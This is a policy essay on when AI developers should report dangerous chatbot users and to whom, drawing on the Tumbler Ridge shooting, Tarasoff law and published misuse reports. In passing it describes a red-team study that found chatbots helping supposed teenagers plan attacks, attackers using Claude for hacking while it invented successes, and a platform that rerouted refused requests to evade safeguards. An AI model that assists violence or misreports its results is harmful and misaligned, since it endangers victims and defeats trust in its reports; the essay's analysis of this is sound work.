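The best evidence comes from Wikipedia traffic around June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney used 32 months of data to compare views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. He reported that views fell abruptly by 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and then kept declining. Views of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop.

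Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell, but only by a few per cent. Sören Preibusch found even less change in people's efforts to protect themselves. Interest in privacy tools rose after the revelations but soon returned to roughly its earlier level.

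These studies measured whether people looked things up, not whether they confided in anyone. A 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues came closer to measuring confiding. They had 239 people talk to the same animated interviewer about their health and feelings, telling some that it was fully automated and others that a human was controlling it. Those who believed no human was involved were less afraid of disclosing things and showed their sadness more openly. If the result holds for chatbots, telling users that people may read their messages could make them more guarded, even without the prospect of a report to the police.

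One study suggests that discouraging candour can lead to deaths. Griffin Edwards compared US states that required therapists to warn potential victims with states that did not, and estimated in 2014 that the laws increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. A single comparison of states is weak evidence for such a large effect, and the finding may not apply to chatbots. But if even part of the effect is real, it could cancel out the benefit of many successful warnings.

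Direct evidence about chatbots is much weaker. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that human reviewers might refer threats against others to the police, which angered many users. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from data OpenAI released that autumn that more than a million users a week were discussing suicide and self-harm. People had evidently not stopped confiding in ChatGPT, but many may never have heard of the announcement, which also said that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Researchers could tell randomly chosen users about a referral policy and measure what they stopped saying. Without such a study, nobody knows whether reporting deters mostly harmless people, mostly dangerous ones or hardly anyone.

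### What happens when police visit someone in distress

About one in five of the people shot dead by police in the United States since 2015 had a known mental illness, according to The Washington Post's database. Police make vast numbers of visits to people in distress and very few end in a death, so this figure doesn't measure the risk of a single visit. The usual harms are less extreme, such as being handcuffed in front of the neighbours or kept in hospital overnight against one's will.

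Training officers has not clearly solved the problem. Sema Taheri's 2016 review of specially trained crisis teams found no clear effect on arrests or officers' safety.

Sending someone other than police looks more promising. In June 2020, Denver began sending a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some emergency calls instead of police. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne (2022) compared the eight police precincts that had the service with the rest of the city and found that reports of the minor offences it targeted fell by 34%, with no sign of a rise in violent crime. These results are a good reason not to send police to a user who is only suicidal. They don't apply to a user who has just bought a gun and named a school, because the teams did not take calls involving weapons or threats.

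Facebook has already tried reporting at scale. It began using software to look for suicidal posts in 2017, and a year later Mark Zuckerberg said it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people. But Facebook published too little for anyone to judge how many of those people needed help or how the visits affected them. The same information is missing for OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter.

### What the public wants

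In August 2025, users complained that OpenAI would hand conversations to the police. Six months later, Canadians were outraged that it had not reported a user. These reactions are compatible because people usually picture themselves as the user in the first case and as the victim in the second.

Good polling on chatbot referrals is scarce, and even a good poll would need careful reading, as polls on an older dispute show. In February 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock it and 38% thought it should not. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, which worded the question differently, found that 46% agreed with Apple's refusal and 35% disagreed.

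If pollsters ask whether OpenAI should have reported the Tumbler Ridge shooter, respondents will overwhelmingly say yes, because they know what she did next. To get an answer that is useful for policy, pollsters would have to tell respondents how many harmless people the police would visit for each attack they prevented.

### How often chatbots refuse to help

Companies would have less need to report would-be attackers if chatbots reliably refused to help them, but in late 2025 many did not. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings, and analysed 720 responses.

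The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused in more than half of cases.

Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, which makes the overall figure misleadingly high. If each chatbot gave 72 responses, Claude gave about 55 of the 86 that discouraged violence, and the other nine chatbots discouraged it in only about 5% of theirs.

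OpenAI criticised the study's method and said it had since introduced newer models. The study's definition of assistance is debatable, since it included ChatGPT's offer of school campus maps, which a teenager could find with any search engine. But the researchers had planted clues to the user's intentions earlier in the conversations, and offering a map is more worrying when a boy has just been asking about school violence. The study tested only the chatbots' answers, so it doesn't show whether the companies would have flagged these accounts for human review.

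Newer results are mixed. OpenAI reported that giving GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, short summaries of earlier warning signs improved its rate of safe responses by 52% in tests about harming others and by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and a relative improvement doesn't show how many responses were still unsafe. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

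Even a perfect refusal has limited value because it denies the user only one source of help. It doesn't change what the user intends to do or alert anyone who could intervene.

### Bans, helplines, alerts and programmes

The other responses differ mainly in who finds out about the danger and whether the company can still see what the user does next.

| Response | Who outside the company learns of the danger | Can the company still see the user? | Does it need the user's cooperation? |
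|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | Nobody | Yes | No |
| Ending a chat or pausing the account | Nobody | Yes, after any pause | No |
| Banning the user | Nobody | Only if it detects a new account | No |
| Suggesting a helpline | The helpline, if the user calls | Yes | Yes |
| Alerting a trusted contact | One adult the user chose | Yes | Yes, in advance |
| Alerting a parent | A parent with a linked account | Yes, unless it also bans the user | Yes, in advance |
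| Referral to an extremism programme | Counsellors | Yes | Usually |
| Referral to the police | The police | Yes, unless it also bans the user | No |

**Bans** stop a user from getting more help from the banned account. They also punish misuse, which may deter others. But Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and a more careful user could switch to a model that runs on a home computer, where no company sees what they do. A ban might also make a user more hostile. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Activity fell in both, but the people who left the pro-Trump forum r/The_Donald became more hostile.

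A ban is a sensible response to someone who is using a chatbot to write malware. If the user may be planning a shooting, a ban alone is close to the worst choice, because it stops the company from monitoring the user without enabling anyone else to do so.

OpenAI has added a milder step. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone is fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A pause interrupts the fixation and still lets the company see whether it resumes, but it is not known whether a pause calms anyone down.

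**Helplines** offer a person who can listen and ask questions. In a 2007 study of 1,085 suicidal callers to US crisis lines, Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that callers' intent to die fell during the call, though the study had no comparison group. The national 988 line says that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to emergency services being sent. But the user has to call. Platformer notes that people can easily ignore a phone number on a screen, and someone who wants to kill a former partner is unlikely to call a helpline.

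**Alerts to someone close** avoid this problem if the user has agreed to them beforehand. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults name one trusted contact, who must accept within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified. A trained reviewer then checks the conversation, ideally within an hour, and the contact receives a short message with no transcript (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

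Few people may have set it up. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no number. When an NPR producer opened a new account, she saw no mention of the feature, and ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, warned that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. The people who most need a contact may therefore be less willing than other users to name one.

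Trusted Contact doesn't cover threats against other people, but since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her, so this rule would have applied if a parent had linked their account. A parent can do things the police can't easily do, such as moving the guns out of the house that evening. But a parent may also be violent, or be the intended victim. Van Rootselaar's mother was one of the first people she killed. Reviewers should check whether a teenager's messages mention the family before alerting a parent.

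**Programmes for people drawn to extremism** try to change participants' intentions. ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that connects users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to some 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, wants to add such a service, combining a specialised chatbot with human counsellors. According to Firstpost's *ChatGPT users showing extremist tendencies may soon be redirected* (2026), ThroughLine was discussing the plan in April with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism, and had not decided when the service should alert the authorities.

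Programmes like this can miss violent people who have no clear ideology. Between 2019 and 2021, teachers in northern England referred Axel Rudakubana three times to Prevent, the British government's counter-extremism programme. Officials closed the case each time, partly because he had no fixed ideology. In July 2024, he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. Van Rootselaar's known messages don't suggest an ideology either.

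A company can combine these responses. When a danger is serious but not yet urgent, the company can refuse the user's requests, keep the account open under close review, alert someone the user trusts, and still call the police if the messages get worse. This only works if reviewers keep watching, because leaving a dangerous account open and then ignoring it is worse than banning it.

### Why OpenAI treats self-harm differently

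In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* stated that the company was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* said that a human therapist, by contrast, would have to report a patient in danger. But a reviewer has only the messages and cannot question the person or arrange treatment as a therapist can.

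OpenAI can't justify the policy by arguing that suicidal users are unlikely to act. Sam Altman suggested in September 2025 that as many as 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT about suicide and then killing themselves, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. This was a rough guess based on worldwide suicides and the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT. A million users a week raise the subject, so the guess would mean that roughly one in 700 of them dies. By comparison, in the illustrative example of screening for violence, fewer than one in 12,000 flagged users was a future attacker.

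The better justification for not reporting suicidal users to the police is that police are often the wrong people to send, and that reporting would break the confidence of the person in danger. Kipnis's argument is strongest here. A suicidal user who fears that the company will send police may stop talking, and the AI would then lose the chance to persuade them to call a friend or a doctor.

For adults, the policy seems unchanged. OpenAI's April 2026 description of its referrals mentions the police only in connection with harm to others, and Trusted Contact, introduced nine days later, alerts a friend or relative. However, neither document repeats the promise not to refer self-harm cases, so users can't be sure it still applies.

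OpenAI has become more willing to contact the authorities about minors. Altman called it "very reasonable" to do so when a young person is talking about suicide and the company can't reach the parents. He then wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that OpenAI would do this if the harm was imminent. The company has not published how often it has done so, if ever.

That policy makes the police a last resort, so it depends on the alerts to parents working. In October 2026, a report found that ChatGPT's safeguards against teenage suicide had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). If the software doesn't detect the danger, OpenAI won't try to reach the parents and will have no reason to call anyone else.

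## Step five: choosing who receives the report and what it says

Two days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI asked the government of British Columbia how to reach the RCMP. The province's director of policing put the company in touch, according to a statement from the premier's office reported by The Globe and Mail and repeated by The Post Millennial. The attack was over by then, so going through the province delayed only the investigation. If OpenAI had decided to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025, it might first have had to ask how to reach the RCMP.

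### Local police, a national contact or a clearinghouse

Local police can do the most about a threat of violence. They can check gun records, guard a school, and send a patrol car within minutes if the dispatcher believes the caller. But the right dispatcher can be hard to reach, because the United States has about 18,000 police forces and a 911 call goes to a centre near the caller. A reviewer in San Francisco who dials 911 about a user in Ohio will reach a San Francisco dispatcher. The reviewer has to look up the number of the user's local police and then convince an officer that the call is not a hoax. Officers have reason to suspect one, because people do make false reports to send armed police to someone's home.

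A national contact point has staff who expect such calls and know which force to alert. O'Leary promised Canada "direct points of contact" because the ministers had asked for them. But a national contact point would still add a step in some cases. The RCMP is the local police force in Tumbler Ridge, but it would have to pass a report about a user in Toronto to that city's own police. The FBI likewise sent the Florida analyst's messages on to the sheriff's office. There was time to do so because he had given himself until the end of the month, but there may not be time if someone threatens to act the next morning.

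It is unclear how far Canada's arrangement has progressed. Altman agreed to it again in March and promised to include Canadian experts on privacy, mental health and policing in OpenAI's safety decisions, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026). By September British Columbia was suing. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) said the lawsuit revealed that OpenAI never delivered the promised reforms, but no court has ruled on that.

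A clearinghouse like the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children receives reports from many companies, so it may notice that two of them have reported the same person, which a local police force would probably miss. But it cannot send officers, and its review takes time. OpenAI's reports to the center can contain the illegal content and information about the user and the child. There is no equivalent body yet for violent threats, although there are proposals for one.

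OpenAI currently refers few enough cases to the police that a small team can telephone the right force about each one. The referrals that Rijo reported for the third quarter average just over two a day worldwide, compared with about 700 child-safety reports a day. A small team could not make hundreds of calls a day, and the police would struggle to handle them. Mike German, a former FBI agent quoted in The Star, warned that more reports might overwhelm the police, and that they can do little with a report that isn't "timely, relevant and actionable".

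Both local and national recipients can mishandle a good tip. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's national tip line that Nikolas Cruz, a 19-year-old in Florida, had guns and might attack a school. The FBI never passed the warning to its Miami office. A few weeks earlier another caller had told the local sheriff's office that Cruz could become a school shooter, and the deputy had not written a report. Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland that February.

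When an attack could happen within a day, a company should call the local police first and then send the same information to the national contact. With more time, it can start with the national contact. Either way, it should follow up until a named officer has accepted the report.

### Hacking: victims and security agencies

The intended victim of a break-in can often act faster than the police, by changing passwords or disconnecting a server, and a few hours can make a difference. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an intruder who went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

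It is safer to warn victims by telephone than by email. In another of these cases, suspected Russian spies copied entire mailboxes from the organisations they had broken into, so they might have read an emailed warning before the victim did. An AI company would also not know how to contact most of the roughly 200 customers whose data a third group took by breaking into one software supplier.

Security agencies are better placed to reach that many organisations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency cannot arrest anyone, but it tells organisations when someone appears to be inside their systems. It reported giving more than 1,200 early warnings about ransomware in 2023. The FBI can trace the attackers and apply for warrants, but this usually takes much longer.

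Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest public timeline of such a case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It also told industry partners, and published the paper in November.

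The account omits the names of the authorities and victims, and when in the ten days they were told. It also cites no law that required or allowed the disclosures. A company may have good reason to delay a warning, because an attacker who realises that one victim knows may disappear before investigators have found the others. That reason mostly stops applying once the company starts banning accounts, since the bans alert the attacker anyway, so the company should warn victims no later than the first ban.

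Anthropic also found that Claude had often exaggerated its successes to the attackers and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The company could confirm only a handful of break-ins. If it had forwarded everything in the logs as fact, some of the 30 organisations would have spent days hunting for an intruder who had never got in, though they still needed to know about the attempt.

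The September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. For some of them it gives the recipients:

| Case | Date given | Whom Anthropic told |
|---|---|---|
| Data thieves suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters | None | Government authorities, industry partners and victims |
| Iran-linked user compiling material for targeting US naval forces | None | Government authorities |
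| Group in northern Yemen developing guided rockets | None | Public- and private-sector partners |
| Covert platform serving virologists | May 2026 | Affected AI developers and government authorities |
| Deceptive dating apps | April 2026 | Other AI developers, Apple and Google |
| Commercial platform profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | June 2026 | Partners who track surveillance companies |

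As a general rule, Anthropic says it shares intelligence "where appropriate". OpenAI used much the same words in its October 2025 threat report, where it counted more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. Outsiders can't use that phrase to predict who will be told about the next case or to criticise a company for telling the wrong people. The published cases are also a small selection, as Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related violations in the year to March 2026.

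The dating-app case shows that a developer's reports may not reach the victims. At least 25,000 people talked to AI personas that posed as real matches and encouraged them to keep paying. Anthropic told the companies that could remove the apps or cut off the models behind them, but it doesn't mention warning the customers. Anthropic may not have known who they were. Apple and Google, which handle app purchases, would have had a better chance of finding out.

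The law limits what a developer can share with each recipient. The Stored Communications Act bans sharing customer records with American government bodies but not with others, so a developer can give a victim the attacker's IP address, though usually not the attacker's prompts. A US law from 2015 lets companies share technical signs of an attack with the government and one another if they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Congress let that law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it, so lawyers should check that it is still in force.

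According to their joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government first about weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography. However, they were reporting a research finding, not a misuse incident.

### Weapons and dangerous research

A user who wants to build a bomb and names a target is making a threat of violence, and the developer should report it to the police like any other such threat. The decision is harder in cases involving biology. Anthropic says that if every malicious user stated an intention to cause harm, its safeguards would probably block them all and it "would report the users to the relevant authorities". OpenAI says more narrowly, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that it may notify law enforcement in egregious cases.

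Most of the cases Anthropic has published are different. In May 2026, its software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can help with vaccine design, but this project was planned for a military research institute. The request came through a platform that disguised its users' location and served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the platform's network, and told the affected AI developers and government authorities.

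In a second case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu, including some on mutations associated with airborne spread between mammals. A strain that spread between people could cause a pandemic. Anthropic describes a ban and changes to its safeguards but does not mention a report to any authority. It may have made one without saying so. If it did not, it is hard to see why the chikungunya project warranted a report and this one did not, unless the military institute and the covert platform made the difference.

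The company says it keeps the scientists' names, institutions and countries out of its public account because they are working researchers, it does not claim that they meant any harm, and identifying them could put them in danger. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Reporting all of them as suspected weapons work would be wrong in most cases.

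The FBI is the obvious recipient for a report about a private person in the United States, because each of its field offices has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot search a laboratory, but they can help judge whether a model's answers gave someone dangerous assistance. They seldom need the user's name to do this.

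If the research belongs to a state programme, reporting it to the local police alerts the government that funds it. A developer would normally report to its own government instead, and the report then becomes intelligence about a foreign country. This can harm people who don't know what they are part of. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought their work was basic or defensive science.

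Sometimes a supplier is the most useful recipient. Anthropic banned a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who was trying to get around European trade controls by buying German-made sensors through a Chinese distributor. If told, the manufacturer could have refused the order and German export officials could have looked for others like it, but Anthropic doesn't mention telling either. Similarly, a company that makes custom DNA could refuse an order for a suspicious biology project.

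### What developers tell each other

A user banned by one developer can switch to another. The platform in the chikungunya case switched automatically, sending a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. The competitor may not have known that it was receiving requests diverted from Claude until Anthropic told it.

Telling others did not stop the operator, who returned within days under new identities, and the virus research continued. Still, each developer sees only its own part of a scheme that uses several developers' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies for the real people it employed, and a third model to make pictures.

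The largest American developers agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The arrangement works best for technical signs, such as a server address or a pattern of payments. Sharing names is much riskier, because a novelist flagged by mistake by one company could lose access to every major chatbot at once, without learning why, and would have to appeal to companies that had trusted the first one. Developers should pass on a name only when their own reviewers have strong evidence of a serious crime, and the receiving company should check its own records before it bans anyone.

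### When the local police are the danger

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in the Chinese city of Changsha, used a Yahoo email account to send a website in New York his notes on a government directive. The directive covered how newspapers should handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Within days the Beijing State Security Bureau asked Yahoo's office in China for information about the account, and Yahoo supplied it. A court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for giving state secrets to foreigners, and he served more than eight.

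Yahoo's general counsel told Congress in 2006 that the company had not known what the investigation was about. The following year a human rights group, the Dui Hua Foundation, published the bureau's request, which mentioned suspected leaking of state secrets. Yahoo's chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologised to Shi's mother at a congressional hearing, and the company settled a lawsuit that Shi's family had helped bring.

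Yahoo could at least say that Chinese law required it to comply with the demand, an excuse unavailable to an AI company that reports a user voluntarily. The case also shows that the name of an offence is a poor guide to what the person did. "Leaking state secrets" sounds serious in any country, but here it meant telling foreigners how the government censored the news.

In some countries, the police or security services misuse AI themselves, so a report to them could reach someone whose account the company has just closed. Anthropic banned a group of accounts that it linked to Chinese public and state security bodies. One user, apparently a police academy student, got Claude to help pick out ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning. In Mali, a consultant who was probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors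 about 25 million SIM cards and can compile a file on a phone number without a court order. OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

Extradition law suggests part of a rule. Most countries will hand over a suspect only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and many refuse if the suspect might face execution. An AI company could likewise report a user to a foreign police force only if

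- the user's conduct, whatever the local name for it, would also be a serious crime in a country that protects free speech;
- the police there are unlikely to torture the user or to use the report to punish politics, religion or sexuality; and
- the report can leave out anything else that would put the user in danger.

Shi Tao's email fails the first condition, as would a private conversation about being gay in a country that imprisons people for it. The rule is also useful inside the United States, where a doctor can go to prison in Texas for performing an abortion that would be legal in California.

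The hardest case is a believable threat of murder, such as a school attack, in a country whose police use torture. The company can try to warn the school or the intended victim directly. If nobody answers and the attack is due in the morning, it should probably call the police anyway, because children may otherwise die. It could first give the police only the place and time, which may be enough to guard a school, and withhold the user's name unless they can't protect people without it.

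The second condition requires a company to decide which governments it trusts, and those it doesn't trust will resent it. But developers already decide which countries to serve. People in blocked countries, including spies and dissidents, still reach the chatbots through software that hides their location, so a reviewer who sees a Dutch internet address may be reading the words of someone in Tehran. The reviewer should establish where the user is before telling any police force. Where European law requires a report, the company has less choice about who gets it.

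### What a good report contains

The officer who receives the report may have ten minutes to decide what to do and has never seen the conversation, so the first lines should give the danger, the place and the time. The rest of the report should separate what the user wrote from what the reviewers concluded. For example, if a user wrote that he owns a rifle, the report should say that he claims to own one, unless someone has checked. The report should also include the chatbot's replies.

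A company should send only what the police need to act, and only what its reviewers have read. It should preserve the rest of the account before automatic deletion removes it, so that investigators can ask a judge for more. It should also keep a dated record of who made the decision, on what evidence and under which rule, including when the decision is not to report. Without such records, nobody can later tell whether the threshold was wrong or a reviewer misapplied it.

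This specimen concerns an invented user, company and town:

> **Possible attack on a warehouse, Friday 6 March, about 6 a.m.**
>
> **To:** Duty officer, Marlow Police Department. Telephoned Wednesday 4 March, 4.10 p.m.; sent in writing at 4.25 p.m.
>
> **From:** Dana Reyes, Example AI safety team, on call day and night. Reference 0417.
>
> **What the user wrote:** Since Sunday he has sent 23 messages about a Marlow warehouse that dismissed him in February. On Monday he said he owned a rifle. Today at 2.32 p.m. he said he would be "at the gate when the morning shift comes in on Friday" and asked how quickly police usually arrive. The chatbot refused to answer and gave him a crisis number.
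>
> **What reviewers think:** Two reviewers read all 23 messages and the replies. Both think he may be planning an attack. Against this, he wrote crime stories with the chatbot in January, though none involved a real place.
>
> **Gaps in the information:** Example AI does not know whether he has a rifle, a criminal record or a history of illness. His address comes from a payment record six months old.
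>
> **Attached:** His name, telephone number and address, and the messages and replies since Sunday. Example AI has preserved the rest of the account and will release it on a valid legal order.
>
> **Next steps:** Example AI asks police to check existing records before visiting him, if time allows, and to tell Dana Reyes if the concern proves unfounded. The account remains open and a reviewer is watching it. Dana Reyes will telephone with any new message or correction.

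The last lines matter because first reports are often incomplete. OpenAI, for example, had to follow up with the police about Van Rootselaar's second account. It also files supplementary reports about child-abuse material, and a company could retract a mistaken report the same way. If it turns out that the man in Marlow was writing another story, Reyes should call the same officer that day, confirm the correction in writing, and ask every other recipient to correct its records.

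Users need a way to request the correction of a mistaken report themselves. OpenAI lets people appeal a ban, but its description of the appeals process does not mention telling the police when a user wins. A user who gets an account back after a mistaken referral may still have a police file that describes them as a possible killer.

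## Being sued for silence, or for reporting

A developer that doesn't report a dangerous user may still face lawsuits from the people that user hurts, even if no law required a report. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, which depend largely on whether a company that has noticed a dangerous user has a legal duty to that user's victims. A user can also sue a company that reports them by mistake.

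### The duty to protect, from Tarasoff onwards

Common-law courts do not usually hold one person liable for failing to stop another from causing harm. If a customer in a café overhears two people planning a murder and goes home without telling anyone, the victim's family has no claim against the customer. Courts make exceptions if the silent person had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim, as a jailer has with a prisoner, or helped to create the danger.

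The best-known special relationship comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. The law professor Anat Lior would like courts to extend the case to AI companies (*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, 2026). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

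In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists of Prosenjit Poddar, who had killed her. A therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim, which may mean warning the victim directly. The police owed Tarasoff no such duty, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. *Tarasoff* is an awkward precedent for a duty to call the police, because a therapist did call them and Poddar still killed her.

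Four years later the same court narrowed the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. The county had released a juvenile offender who had indicated that he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court held that the county did not have to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened any particular child. In a 1985 statute, California's legislature similarly limited psychotherapists' duty, which they can meet by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

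By Lior's count, 29 states now impose some version of the duty on therapists, 17 only permit them to disclose a threat, and four do neither. In a 1999 Texas case, a psychiatrist's patient had talked of killing his stepfather and then killed him. State law allowed the psychiatrist to tell the police, but the Texas Supreme Court refused to require it. By contrast, Washington's supreme court held in 2016 that a psychiatrist's duty could cover foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named as targets.

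### Does an AI company fit?

Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the attack on the school, argues that OpenAI had a therapist's duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist to some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That is true, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a duty, because judges can recognise new special relationships. In 2018 the California Supreme Court recognised one between universities and their students during class, after a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, stabbed another in a chemistry laboratory.

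A bigger difficulty for Stacey is that a therapist takes charge of a patient's care, can ask questions and can start the process of having the patient committed, while OpenAI can do little more than close an account. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a website owed no duty to a user who died from drugs he bought from a dealer he met there. But a chatbot that discusses someone's troubles for months is much closer to a therapist than a message board is, so *Dyroff* may not decide the matter either.

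The families have a better case on foreseeability. They allege that OpenAI's reviewers concluded that Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people. If the families prove this, a jury will not have to decide what an ordinary company should have predicted, because the reviewers had already recognized the danger. OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold for a referral.

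*Thompson* is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs because they would need to show that there was an identifiable victim. They could argue that the pupils were an identifiable group, since the town has 2,400 people and only one secondary school. But US prosecutors say Van Rootselaar raised the idea of attacking the school only in January 2026, seven months after the review. Unless the June messages pointed to the school or to named people, OpenAI could not have known whom to warn. It could still have called the RCMP, but the county in *Thompson* could also have called the police, and the court did not require it to.

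### Lior's case for extending the duty

Lior argues that a company with special knowledge of a serious danger, and the ability to act on it with a phone call, resembles the therapist in the way that mattered in *Tarasoff*. She thinks the *Tarasoff* duty may suit AI companies even better, because a therapist must break strict confidentiality rules to give a warning, while the rules for chatbots are weaker. A negligence case would also focus on what employees knew and did, which a jury can judge more easily than whether a model's design is defective.

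She acknowledges that even trained therapists predict violence badly, that content reviewers are not clinicians, and that many threats name no target. A duty that covers hundreds of millions of people could also expose harmless users and encourage surveillance, and it is unclear whether a company would have to do more than give a warning. In a later article, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, Lior (2026) therefore proposed a narrow duty that would arise only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case.

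Her point about confidentiality can also be used against her argument. A therapist's secrecy is part of a relationship in which the therapist accepts responsibility for the patient, and the court in *Tarasoff* made an exception because of that responsibility. A company that owes its users less seems more like the customer in the café.

Judges have a stronger reason to refuse the duty, because they would be making a rule for everyone a company flags while hearing a case about the one user who killed. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, while OpenAI has more than a billion users. In a lawsuit over a massacre, nobody represents the thousands of harmless users it would report to the police under a stricter duty. A court could reasonably leave that trade-off to legislators, who can hear from those users as well as from victims.

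### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April 2026. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said they would probably seek more than US$1 billion (CP24, 2026). On 2 September, 30 more people who were at the school during the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar suits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

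In the September suits, the families also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff, and that Altman approved the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision and said that he oversees the investigators himself, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. If the families are right, a jury might conclude that OpenAI was protecting its reputation, whereas on Kwon's account the people responsible for the decision made a difficult judgement.

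British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. Their complaint makes eight claims under California law. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the consultant Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) compared the complaints and found that these claims have the same headings as the first eight in Stacey's suit. The table explains six of them.

| Claim | What the province alleges | What the court has yet to decide |
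|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn law enforcement | Reviewers recommended telling the RCMP, and leaders declined | Whether a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* covers an AI company |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had removed for violent misuse | Whether a chatbot is something a company can "entrust", like a car |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI kept supplying the service knowing of the danger | Whether it had actual knowledge and intent |
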